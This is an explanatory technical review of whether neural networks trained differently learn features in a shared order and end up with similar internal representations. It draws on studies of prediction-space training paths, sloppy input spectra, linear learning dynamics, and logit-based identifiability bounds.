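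Networks with different architectures depart from the shortest route in similar ways, which is the best evidence that they share more than their endpoints. On that route, the predictions for all pictures move towards the correct labels at the same rate. Halfway along, a ten-class network would give each picture's correct label a probability of 66% and each of the others 3.8%, so it would already classify every training picture correctly. Real networks become confident about some pictures while they are still wrong about others. The endpoints do not determine which pictures a network learns first, but Mao and colleagues suggest that the networks all fit the same easy pictures early and the same hard ones late.

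Ordinary PCA also gave a low-dimensional map, with 91% of the variance in three dimensions, but it distorted the shape, and the shortest route no longer appeared far from all the networks' paths. The team also measured distances from the route directly in the full prediction space, so the conclusion about the detour does not depend on a map.

These results support a modest version of Premise 2. Different networks share a broad order of learning, which Mao and colleagues later attributed partly to sloppy data. But the experiment did not compare the networks' stiff directions or examine their internal activity. The leading coordinates also contain little detail about particular pictures. When Mao and colleagues built the map from only 50 of the 50,000 training pictures, it looked much the same. The leading coordinates are therefore more likely to describe how far a network has progressed than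 whether it has learned to detect wheels.

### Do language models behave the same way?

*The Hidden Geometry of Learning* (Mao, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the same research group, reports similarly low-dimensional paths for other training methods, including self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. No published study appears to have repeated the 2,296-run experiment on language models, but several have compared language models' predictions during training in other ways.

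The closest study is *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, by Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025). They described each checkpoint by the log-probabilities it gave to about 10,000 texts, arranged so that squared distances between checkpoints approximate the KL divergence. They then applied PCA to five sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. The paths of the different sizes overlapped in the leading components and separated in the later ones, much as one would expect from the image classifiers. But Kishino and colleagues do not report how much of the variance the leading components capture, and all the models had similar architectures and training data.

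They also compared how far the weights and the predictions moved. Late in training, as the number of elapsed steps grew tenfold, the squared distance between weights also grew roughly tenfold, but the squared distance between predictions grew only about 1.6-fold. Much of the drift in the weights therefore hardly affected the predictions. This fits Premise 1, although exact symmetries could account for some of that drift.

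Other results show that language models do not simply become more alike as they improve. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between Pythia models that differed only in their seed, with sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. They found four phases:

- Until about step 16, the models gave nearly equal probabilities to all words, and their similarity hardly changed.
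- Between steps 16 and 256, they quickly became more alike as they learned how common each word is.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they quickly grew apart as they began to use context.
- After that, they slowly became more alike again. The larger models did so faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

The models' average error fell throughout, so for a time they were all getting closer to the correct distribution while getting farther from one another. Models that approach the same distribution evidently need not take the same path to it.

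Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) report much closer agreement in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained a transformer and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order, with six seeds each. From step 80 until training ended at step 4,000, the log-probabilities that any two of these models gave to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93.

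The two findings are compatible because a correlation ignores some differences that the KL divergence detects. Fehlauer and colleagues give the example of two models that rank words by how common they are, but with different degrees of confidence. The models' log-probabilities would be almost perfectly correlated even though their predictions differed. Much of the agreement may also reflect simple statistics. Michaelov and colleagues could explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities from a word's frequency, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how similar its meaning is to that of the context.

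Fehlauer and colleagues found that models trained with different seeds came to similar predictions for common words and for function words such as "the", but their predictions for rare words were farther apart at the end of training than at the start.

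## How the training data decide what is learned first

Networks of different designs follow similar paths in prediction space. In their 2025 theory paper, Mao and colleagues argue that the cause must lie in the task. Large networks can fit even random labels, so limited flexibility cannot explain the similarity.

They suspect that the main cause is sloppy data, meaning inputs whose correlation matrix has eigenvalues that fall by a roughly constant factor from one to the next. Photographs are an example. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) found that five directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 pixel values each. The remaining eigenvalues form a long tail, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Mao and colleagues found similar spectra in recordings of birds and in text.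 For the text, they measured the internal activity of BERT, a trained language model, so part of that pattern may come from the model.

They also trained linear networks on CIFAR-10. These networks can only add up weighted pixel values or fixed functions of them. They never fitted the data perfectly, but their paths looked much like those of deep networks. The resemblance matters because researchers can calculate the whole path of a linear model.

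### The linear case

Suppose a model predicts w·xᵢ for example i, and the correct answer is yᵢ. The residual is rᵢ = w·xᵢ − yᵢ, and the loss is the average of ½rᵢ² over n examples. One step of gradient descent with learning rate α changes the weights by

Δw = −(α/n) Σⱼ rⱼ xⱼ

and therefore changes the residual on example i by

Δrᵢ = −α Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ rⱼ, with Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ / n

An error on example j thus affects the prediction for example i in proportion to the overlap between their inputs. The matrix K of these overlaps has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the correlation matrix of the input variables. Each eigenvalue λ belongs to one direction in input space, called a mode, and equals the variance of the inputs along it (if their mean is zero). Every step multiplies the residual in that mode by 1 − αλ, so after t steps

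r(t) = (1 − αλ)ᵗ · r(0)

Take a learning rate of 0.5 and eigenvalues λᵢ = exp(−(i−1)/2), each about 61% of the one before:

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Steps to cut the residual to a tenth | Share of the initial squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 39% |
| 6 | 0.082 | 55 | 3.2% |
| 11 | 0.0067 | 680 | 0.27% |
| 16 | 0.00055 | 8,300 | 0.022% |
| 21 | 0.000045 | 101,000 | 0.0018% |

The last column assumes, as Mao and colleagues do, that the true weights are equally large on average in every direction. Low-variance modes then contribute little error, because the inputs hardly vary along them. A thousand steps cut the residual to a tenth or less in the first 11 modes, and a million steps do so in only the first 25.

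In this model, gradient descent learns the stiff directions first, because the Fisher matrix is the correlation matrix of the inputs, as it was in the two-thermometer example. There, one step at a learning rate of 0.5 removes 99.5% of the error in the sum of the weights, while removing 90% of the error in their difference takes about 460 steps. The calculation also fits Song and colleagues' finding that most progress happens outside the few stiffest directions, since gradient descent learns those directions early and the flatter ones over the rest of training.

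Since K does not depend on the weights, Premise 2 holds for linear models.

### What sets the number of dimensions

The path of a run that starts from weights w₀ has two parts:

r(t) = −(I − αK)ᵗ y + (I − αK)ᵗ X w₀

where X is the matrix of inputs. The part that contains y is the same for every run. The part that contains w₀ differs between runs and fades as they learn. Mao and colleagues analysed how many dimensions a large collection of such paths occupies, and found that the answer depends on three quantities:

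- The decay rate c is the logarithm of the ratio between successive eigenvalues (0.5 in the table). It has opposite effects on the two parts. With a flat spectrum, all modes shrink together and the shared part is a straight line. With sloppy data, the modes finish at different times, so the shared path bends into new dimensions. But sloppy data also confine most of the differences between runs to a few modes, which disappear quickly.
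- The scale of the initial weights, compared with the true weights, determines how much the differences between runs matter. If the initial weights are small, all the runs start near the same point and the shared part dominates.
- The training time T determines how many slow modes have had time to change. Longer training generally spreads the runs over more dimensions.

Their phase diagram shows how many dimensions are needed to capture 95% of the variance for each combination of these quantities. When the initial weights are small, few dimensions are needed for most decay rates and training times. The exception is along a line where the logarithm of T is proportional to c and the two parts of the path are similarly important. When the initial weights are larger, data with a nearly flat spectrum require many dimensions at every training time, while very sloppy data can still require few if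 training is short. Mao and colleagues place most of their CIFAR-10 experiments in the region of small initial weights, sloppy data and short training.

Random batches also add spread. Mao and colleagues derive an upper bound in which this contribution is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

According to the phase diagram, training runs that start close together stay on a low-dimensional manifold even when the data have a flat spectrum. If the runs start at the same point and all the eigenvalues are equal, they follow the same straight line. The low-dimensional manifold found in the experiments therefore does not show that the data are sloppy.

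### What the theory predicts

Sloppy model theory predicts that every network will learn early the inputs that vary strongly and also help predict the target. Inputs that help predict the target but vary little are learned later, or not at all if training stops first. Strong variation is not enough on its own. In a set of photographs, for example, overall brightness may vary a great deal without helping to tell cats from dogs. A linear model quickly corrects its weight on brightness, but the correct weight is close to zero.

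This meets part of the standard for a real forecast, because a researcher can calculate the modes and their learning times before training. As a rough rule, gradient descent reduces the residual in a low-variance mode below a tenth of its initial value once αλT exceeds 2.3.

In *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2021) proved that deep linear networks with wide hidden layers also learn fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, whatever the labels are. In their experiments, linear networks and ordinary convolutional networks learned to classify individual pictures in strongly correlated orders, even though their architectures differ.

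Their explanation of why networks take longer to fit random labels supports the other half of the prediction. In natural images, the high-variance directions are often correlated with the class, so much of the initial error lies in fast modes. Shuffling the labels breaks this correlation without changing the inputs or their variances, so more of the initial error lies in slow modes.

However, the modes don't match well with the features that interpretability researchers study. Ramesh and colleagues explain that the correlation between two pixels in a natural image depends mostly on the distance between them, and that the eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves. The highest-variance modes are the longest waves, which describe broad regions of light and colour. A wheel or an ear is a combination of many waves, and its position varies from picture to picture, so knowing when a network learns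 each wave isn't enough to predict when it will learn to detect wheels.

### An experiment with synthetic data

In real datasets, the input spectrum is hard to separate from everything else that makes pictures learnable, so Mao and colleagues used artificial data in an appendix to their paper on the 2,296 runs. They drew 5,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, each with 200 numbers, from a Gaussian distribution. In one version, all directions had almost the same variance, while in the other, the variance fell by a factor of about 1.6 from each direction to the next, as in the table above. A small random network, the "teacher", assigned each example to one of five classes. The team then trained 160 "student" networks with one or two hidden layers, varying the optimiser, batch size, weight decay and random start.

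The training manifold was low-dimensional for both kinds of data. For the non-sloppy data, the first ten coordinates captured 87% of the stress according to the paper's main text, but 99% according to its appendix. The figure for sloppy data was slightly lower. The kind of data had a larger effect on how closely the networks agreed. The map separated architectures and training methods more clearly on the non-sloppy data, while these choices mattered less on the sloppy data.

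The team then started networks in ten widely separated regions, using large initial weights so that each network began by giving nearly all its probability to one class. With sloppy data, the paths from different regions soon merged, while non-sloppy data kept them more distinct and the first three coordinates captured less of the stress. Ten coordinates still captured 85% of the stress for both kinds of data.

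These results agree well with the later theory. When networks start close together, there is little spread between runs for sloppy data to remove, but the data still bend the shared path, which would explain the slightly lower stress figure. When networks start far apart, sloppy data bring them together sooner. The separation between architectures also makes sense, but the single linear model cannot explain it because all its runs have the same K.

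The two papers conflict on whether networks with very unusual starting points stay on a low-dimensional manifold. The earlier paper reports that they do, but the theory paper cites its experiments as evidence that they do not. Different measures may account for some of this conflict, since the phase diagram counts dimensions by variance and not by explained stress, which favours the largest dimensions.

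Another result from the earlier paper confirms that low dimension is a weak test. When Mao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, the paths were still low-dimensional, although there was no real pattern to learn. The linear theory predicts this, because any fixed set of labels y produces a shared path. The degree of agreement between architectures is better evidence that the data determine what networks learn, but the synthetic experiment compared only two similar architectures, and the team judged their separation by eye.

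### A decisive feature with little variance

If the correct answer depended only on mode 21 in the table, a linear model would still have about 80% of its initial error after 10,000 steps. If a network learned such a feature early, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

Natural images provide a partial test, because fine detail has little variance but still carries information about the class. Ramesh and colleagues filtered ImageNet photographs to keep only a band of fine detail, which left them unrecognisable to a person. A network trained on these images classified more than 65% of new ones correctly. In CIFAR-10, even the lowest-variance band of directions gave 20% accuracy, twice the rate expected from guessing.

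Networks trained on ordinary pictures hardly used the fine detail in them. When Ramesh and colleagues took a network trained on full ImageNet photographs and removed the coarse structure from the test pictures, its accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, even though the remaining fine detail had been enough for a network trained on it alone. Noise probably doesn't explain this, because in another of their datasets, of driving scenes, the signal was stronger than the estimated noise even in the lowest-variance directions.

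This is good evidence for the prediction, but a photograph without its coarse structure looks unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network might fail on it even if it normally makes some use of fine detail. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a low-variance feature is the only clue. Ramesh and colleagues stress that natural images contain much the same information about their class at many scales, so networks can usually do well without the slow modes.

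The prediction also depends on preprocessing, because input variances depend on units, just as Fisher eigenvalues do. Multiplying the inputs along mode 21 by 148 would raise its eigenvalue to 1, and a linear model would then learn it as fast as the first mode, even though the information in the data would be unchanged. A forecast therefore has to specify the preprocessing.

### Inputs with a flat spectrum

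If every direction has the same variance, the linear formula gives every mode the same learning time, so it predicts no order. This is nearly the case for networks trained on modular arithmetic, where every number occurs equally often.

Hacohen and Weinshall whitened their pictures, rescaling them so that all directions had equal variance. Different networks then learned the pictures in less similar orders, but some similarity remained. Input variance is therefore only one cause of the shared order. Hacohen and Weinshall suggest that it dominates at the beginning of training and that other factors gradually take over.

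An older theory identifies one such factor. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied linear networks with one hidden layer and whitened inputs. They split the correlation between inputs and outputs into modes, each of which links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs with some strength s. Let u be how much of a mode the network has learned, calculated as the product of its weights into and out of the hidden layer. If the two weights are equal, then

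τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is a time constant, the inverse of the learning rate. The factor s − u is the remaining error. The factor u makes learning slow at first, because when both weights are close to zero, changing either one has little effect on the output. The solution is an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau followed by a rapid rise. The time to reach half the final value is

t = (τ/2s) · log((s − u₀)/u₀)

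where u₀ is the starting value. With u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 1 takes 3.5τ and a mode of strength 0.1 takes 23τ. Networks can therefore have a shared order of learning even with a flat input spectrum, as long as some input patterns are more strongly related to the output than others.

Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations in which networks learned the attributes of 32 items arranged in a branching tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves closely, and so did a nonlinear network. Saxe and colleagues warned, however, that agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), a 2019 follow-up used the same type of network to reproduce several patterns in how children learn concepts, including progressive differentiation, in which children distinguish broad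 categories before narrow ones.

If a task has equal input variances and equal mode strengths, neither theory predicts an order. Small differences in the initial weights could then decide what each network learns first.

### Networks that change their own features

The calculation for linear models relies on K staying fixed. A deep network has a counterpart to K, called the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much an update on one example changes the prediction for another. Mao and colleagues extend their results to models in which this kernel is fixed. Each architecture then has its own kernel, which can have a sloppy spectrum even when the inputs do not. The data alone therefore do not determine the order in which features are learned.

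The extension to several kernels also does not prove that different architectures learn the same things. Mao and colleagues show that a collection of M different kernels still produces a low-dimensional manifold if all their spectra decay quickly, but their bound on the decay weakens by a factor of M. The proof limits the total number of dimensions, but the weaker bound leaves room for each architecture to have some of its own.

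When a network changes its features during training, the kernel changes too. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a theoretical study of such networks, notes that adding even one hidden layer to a linear network greatly changes the learning dynamics, although the network can still represent only linear functions. In the equation from Saxe and colleagues, the change in dynamics comes from the factor 2u, which acts as the sensitivity of the output to the weights. This factor grows as the network learns the mode, so learning speeds up once a mode is partly learned.

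This can reverse the predicted order. Suppose input A has variance 1 and a true weight of 0.1, while input B has variance 0.5 and a true weight of 1, and each affects a separate output. A linear model without a hidden layer reduces its error on A twice as fast, because only the variance matters. With a hidden layer, the equation for each input becomes

τ du/dt = 2u(s − λu)

where λ is the input's variance and s is the variance times the true weight, which is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. Starting from u = 0.001, the network half-learns B after 6.9τ and A only after 23τ.

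The random start can also affect the order in which modes are learned. A mode of strength 1 that starts at 0.000001 takes 6.9τ to reach half its final value, while a weaker mode of strength 0.7 that starts at 0.001 takes 4.7τ. Two runs on the same data could therefore learn modes of similar strength in different orders, though a large enough difference in strength would outweigh the random start.

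Hacohen and Weinshall's proof covers very wide networks with weights of a standard size, whereas Saxe and colleagues assume small initial weights. To predict the order in which a new network will learn features, a researcher has to know which set of assumptions fits it better, and ordinary networks may fall between the two. The prediction is safest for inputs that have both high variance and high relevance to the target.

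### The order of learning in language models

In text, input variance corresponds to word frequency if each example is a single word, represented by a list of zeros with a 1 in that word's position. The correlation matrix is then diagonal, and its eigenvalues are the word frequencies. By the linear formula, a word that makes up one example in 10,000 takes about ten times as long to learn as one that makes up one in 1,000. The theory therefore ranks words exactly as a simple count would, so in this case it cannot predict the order of learning any better than the count does.

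In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models acquire skills in a common order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals. They ran these on training checkpoints of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task.

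Models learned tasks in a similar order. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models learned copying early, then simple string operations, then changes of word form, and later translation and harder reasoning. The correlation was 0.87 even between a model trained mostly on code and one trained mostly on ordinary language. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a composite task no earlier than the simple tasks it was built from.

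The agreement depends heavily on how learning is defined, though. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to between 0.50 and 0.53, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They prefer the fixed threshold because a weak model can reach half of a very low best score without being able to do the task. But a fixed threshold also favours agreement because easy tasks cross it early in every model, and because Liu and colleagues ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last.

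These results support a shared order of learning, but they do not show that input variance causes it, because Liu and colleagues did not compare the order with the spectrum of the training text. Difficulty or the frequency of similar examples could also explain the order.

Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of held-out composite tasks. For each task they extracted a vector from the model's internal activity, then estimated the held-out curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. On average, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variance, depending on the model. This links the order of learning to internal representations, which the linear theory does not do. But the method requires the vectors and the other tasks' learning curves from the same model, so it cannot predict what a network will learn before the network is trained.

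## Whether similar predictions imply similar internal representations

Networks' shared order of learning and shared paths in prediction space are both similarities in their outputs. Premise 3 extends the similarity to their internal representations, but this does not necessarily follow, even for a network with two small layers.

### One function, many hidden layers

A two-layer linear network turns an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x, and then into an output W₂h. Choose any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden activity becomes Qh, but the output is

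W₂Q⁻¹ · QW₁x = W₂W₁x

which is the same as before for every possible input.

Suppose that each layer has two neurons and that both weight matrices are the identity, so the network simply copies its input. Let Q have the rows (1, 3) and (0, 1). Its inverse has the rows (1, −3) and (0, 1). Three inputs then have these hidden activities:

| Input (and output) | Hidden activity before | Hidden activity after |
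|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B = (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| C = (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (2.5, 0.5) |

Before the change, A and B are at right angles and C is closer to A. Afterwards, A and B are 18° apart and C is closer to B. The first hidden neuron, which previously carried only the first input, now carries the first input plus three times the second.

A researcher who compared single neurons, or the distances between inputs in hidden activity, would conclude that the two networks learned different things. A linear probe, which estimates a property as a weighted sum of the hidden activity, would work equally well on both, because its weights can be refitted to undo Q. Whether the representations count as similar therefore depends on which changes one ignores.

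Replacing the 3 in Q with any other number also leaves the outputs unchanged, so these networks lie along an exactly flat direction of the Fisher matrix. Analyzing stiff directions cannot show which of these networks training will produce.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way a two-layer linear network can solve a task perfectly. Besides being multiplied by Q, the hidden layer can carry information irrelevant to the task, as long as the second layer cancels it out. In their simulations, linear regression from hidden layers with this extra information predicted the activity of other networks well, even networks that computed a different function. Prediction in the other direction was poor because the other networks lacked the extra information.

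This freedom allows absurd results. Braun and colleagues found a network that solves a small classification task perfectly while its hidden activities for the items form the outline of an elephant. They then altered the weights of a nonlinear network trained on MNIST digits until its hidden activity for 1,024 images looked like a picture of two elephants. The predicted label of every training image stayed the same, although the probabilities could change.

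Networks that make similar predictions have less room to differ internally when the task is more demanding. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that agreement on a detailed task guarantees agreement on any coarser task derived from it. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the whole input, and two networks that agree on that must have similar representations, in the sense that they contain the same usable information. By this reasoning, a classifier with ten labels should have more room to vary internally than a language model that must predict every next word.

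### What identical predictions guarantee

For the last hidden layer of many networks, identical predictions do imply closely related representations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for models of the form

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where f(x) is the activity of the last hidden layer and g(y) is a vector of weights for label y. Most classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2, whose labels are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

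The proof is short. In the ratio of the probabilities of two labels a and b, the denominators cancel, which leaves

log p(a|x) − log p(b|x) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b))

If a second network, with f′ and g′, makes exactly the same predictions, then

f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b))

Every pair of labels gives one such equation. Suppose the last layer has M neurons in both networks, and that M pairs of labels can be found whose difference vectors point in independent directions. Collecting these vectors as the columns of the matrices L and L′ gives

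Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and so f′(x) = A f(x) with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ

The matrix A is the same for every input. The argument doesn't depend on how the networks compute f, so it applies to different architectures as well as different seeds.

The condition on the difference vectors requires at least M + 1 labels, where M is the number of neurons in the last layer. The smallest GPT-2 model easily has enough, since M is 768 and its labels are about 50,000 tokens. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten labels, so it can meet the condition only if its last layer has at most nine neurons, and most CIFAR-10 classifiers have many more.

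Even where the theorem applies, it allows A to be any invertible matrix, including Q from the example above. It guarantees that a linear probe will transfer after a suitable change of weights, but not that neurons, distances or angles will match. It also covers only the last hidden layer, while interpretability researchers study all layers.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. After the best linear matching, the models' last layers were much more strongly correlated than the three earlier layers they tested. We would expect this from the theorem, but it does not strictly apply here because the models differ in width and in their predictions.

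### When predictions are merely close

Two separately trained networks do not make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that having predictions close in KL divergence does not guarantee any similarity between their internal representations.

Suppose two networks classify an image of a cat. The first gives probabilities of 0.999 for cat, 0.0009 for dog and 0.0001 for truck, and the second swaps the last two. The KL divergence between their predictions is only 0.0018, because both assign cat a probability of 0.999. But the first network places the image nearer to dogs than to trucks, and the second does the opposite. If both unlikely labels become ten times less likely, the divergence also falls by a factor of ten, but the networks still rank them in opposite orders.

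The proof uses the same idea on a larger scale. It starts with a network whose representations form one cluster per label, then rearranges the clusters and their label vectors to make a second network. Lengthening the label vectors makes both networks more confident. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between their predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between their representations, after the best linear matching, stayed at about 0.001.

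This pair was constructed by hand, and the evidence from trained networks is weaker. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers with nearly equal test losses had only two neurons in their last layers. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. Their average correlation was 0.55, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close. These classifiers show that networks with similar losses can differ internally, a weaker result than the theorem. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also forces unrelated classes to be neighbours, and which ones may be random.

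A stricter measure of closeness restores the guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between two networks' logits, which are the scores f(x)·g(y) before the network converts them to probabilities, shifted to average zero across the labels. They proved that if this distance is small enough, the networks' last layers must be nearly linear transformations of each other. In the cat example, the distance stays at 3.1 however unlikely the dog and truck labels become.

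KL divergence can also limit the logit distance, but only if no label's probability ever falls below some value τ:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor in front of the KL divergence about 23 million. The divergence would have to be below about 0.00000004 to guarantee a logit distance below 1.

The guarantee based on logits is itself weakest for sloppy representations. For a last layer with m dimensions, the average correlation is at least

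1 − (logit distance)² / (mμ)

where μ is the variance of the logits along the m-th largest direction. If there are ten dimensions and the variance starts at 1 and falls tenfold from each to the next, μ is 10⁻⁹, and the bound says nothing unless the logit distance is below 0.0001. The average counts every dimension equally, so two networks could still agree on the few dimensions with high variance.

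Nielsen and colleagues also tested whether recognisable features survive when one network learns to imitate another. They trained a "teacher" on pictures of birds to recognise both the class of bird and an attribute such as the colour of its crest. "Students" then learned from the teacher's predictions about the class alone:

| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy of a linear probe for attributes | Average correlation with teacher |
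|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student that minimised KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student that minimised the difference in logits | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |

Guessing would give about 3% on the attributes. The first kind of student classified birds as well as the teacher did but lost nearly all the linearly readable information about attributes. This is direct evidence against Premise 3, and it concerns features a person would recognise. However, the students that matched logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so part of the difference may reflect better imitation overall.

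### Pressures that could restore the link

Trained networks usually have more similar internal representations than these results require. Something other than their predictions must therefore limit which representations they learn, most likely small weights and noise.

In the two-neuron example, the squared weights add up to 4 in the original network and 22 in the altered one, so weight decay would favour the original. Braun and colleagues proved that the solutions with the smallest weights all represent inputs with the same distances and angles between them. These solutions can still differ by a rotation, so small weights do not determine what any single neuron represents.

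Noise in the weights has a similar effect. If the two inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and every weight is disturbed by a small random error of equal variance, the average squared error in the output is about 5.5 times larger for the altered network. Noise in the inputs affects both networks equally because it passes through the product W₂W₁, which is the same in both. For the same reason, they perform equally well on new data. Braun and colleagues proved that robustness to noisy weights determines the representation in linear networks, but accuracy on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not.

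Different pressures on the weights can lead to different representations. When Braun and colleagues minimised the size of the weights, the geometry of the hidden layer reflected both the inputs and the targets. When they maximised robustness to noise in the weights, it reflected only the targets. The two geometries coincide if the inputs are whitened. Otherwise, two networks trained under different pressures could have different representations, even if the data fully determine the representation in each.

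The random batches and finite steps of SGD also act roughly like a penalty on the size of the gradients, even when nobody adds one. In a two-layer linear network, the second layer's gradient is proportional to the hidden activity, and the first layer's gradient depends on the second layer's weights, so the penalty keeps the hidden activity and those weights small.

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) explains a theorem, first stated in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), about the effect of this pressure. The theorem covers deep linear networks of any depth that are wide enough for the task and placed between fixed layers, which can differ between networks. Most of the perfect solutions have unrelated representations, but the perfect solutions with the smallest gradients have the same representation up to rotation and scale, even if the networks receive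 their inputs in different units.

Weight decay can break this agreement. Suppose networks A and B receive the same two inputs, except that one input is in units that make its values 100 times larger in B. With weight decay and two layers, that input contributes ten times as much to the hidden activity in B as in A. The gradient penalty avoids this because it acts on the hidden activity, which need not change when the units do. Weight decay therefore makes networks more alike when they receive the same inputs, but it can make them differ when they receive the same information in different forms.

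The starting weights matter too. Ziyin and Chuang note that if the steps are infinitely small and there is no weight decay, the matrix

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ

never changes during training. Networks with different large starting weights therefore keep different representations. If all the starting weights are close to zero, this matrix stays close to zero as well, which leads to nearly the smallest weights that solve the task.

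The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Ziyin and Chuang say that perfect alignment is lost unless the network's remaining errors are random noise unrelated to the input. Perfect alignment also fails if each network sees some features that the other does not, or if the aligned solution is too sharp for SGD to reach with its step size. The proof identifies the best solutions under the gradient penalty but does not show that SGD finds them. The model is also idealised in that all its layers end up with the same representation, whereas the layers of a useful deep network do different things. The theorem is still valuable because it shows that training can produce a similarity that the predictions alone do not require.

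*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that two pressures can lead networks to very different solutions to the same task. The networks must reproduce a brief signal after a delay. When the weights are kept small, a single pattern of activity holds the signal throughout the delay. Keeping the activity low instead leads to a long chain of patterns that pass the signal along and amplify it shortly before it is needed. In a simplified version of the problem, the best length of the chain is proportional to λ^(−1/4), where λ is the strength of the weight penalty, so a penalty 16 times weaker doubles the length. The number of dimensions a network uses for this task therefore depends on these pressures as well as on the task.

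In the networks with low activity, the patterns with the most variance were not the ones that most affected the output. Comparing such networks by their highest-variance patterns could therefore miss the patterns that most affect the output.

Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, reached a related conclusion about transducers, abstract machines that update a hidden state as they receive inputs and produce outputs. Transducers with the same behaviour can have very different internal structures. But if they are linear and have no more dimensions than they need, those with nearly the same behaviour have nearly the same structure, with an error at most proportional to the difference in behaviour. Having no spare dimensions limits how much the internal structure can vary, as small weights do in Braun and colleagues' networks.

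Premise 3 is therefore false as stated. A defensible version is that networks with similar predictions form similar representations if they were also trained under similar pressures, and if those pressures were strong enough to rule out other representations. A forecast based on this version needs to specify the optimiser, the weight decay and the starting weights, which the Fisher matrix of the predictions does not include.

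### Rajpal and Goodman's reservoir

Rajpal and Goodman, who proposed that parameter-space compression underlies the convergence of representations, tested a version of the idea in a small network. The network has a reservoir of 500 recurrent units with fixed random connections. A trained linear layer, the bottleneck, compresses their activity to ten numbers, and a regression on these numbers predicts the next input. The inputs come from chaotic systems such as the Lorenz attractor, whose true state consists of three numbers.

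They varied five settings, including the strength of the recurrent connections and how quickly the units forget, in 100 combinations within about 30% of the best values. They then measured how much a summary of the learned representation revealed about which combination had produced it:

Λ = 1 − I(θ; F(V)) / I(θ; F(X))

Here θ is the combination of settings, and I is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another. F(X) summarises the reservoir's activity, and F(V) summarises the three main directions of activity in the bottleneck. Λ is 1 when F(V) contains no information about the settings, and 0 when it contains as much as F(X) does.

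Over 100 passes through the training data, Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96, with half of the rise in the first eight passes. In two control experiments, Rajpal and Goodman removed the real task, either by shuffling the target in time or by taking it from another sequence. Λ still rose to about 0.85 before levelling off, so about two-fifths of the increase did not require the real task. With noisy inputs, Λ reached about 0.95 in the controls and approached 1 in the networks with the real task.

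The contrast with the controls is good evidence that learning the task made the summary less dependent on the reservoir's settings. The rise in Λ does not depend on how one summarises the reservoir and estimates the information, but its level does, so the starting value of 0.78 is harder to interpret.

A high Λ does not show that the networks learned the same representation. F(V) is a single number, the amount of information the bottleneck activity contains about the system's true state. If one network represented the first two coordinates of that state and another represented the last two, both could have the same F(V). F(V) also stays the same under invertible linear transformations, so it could not distinguish the two networks in the matrix example.

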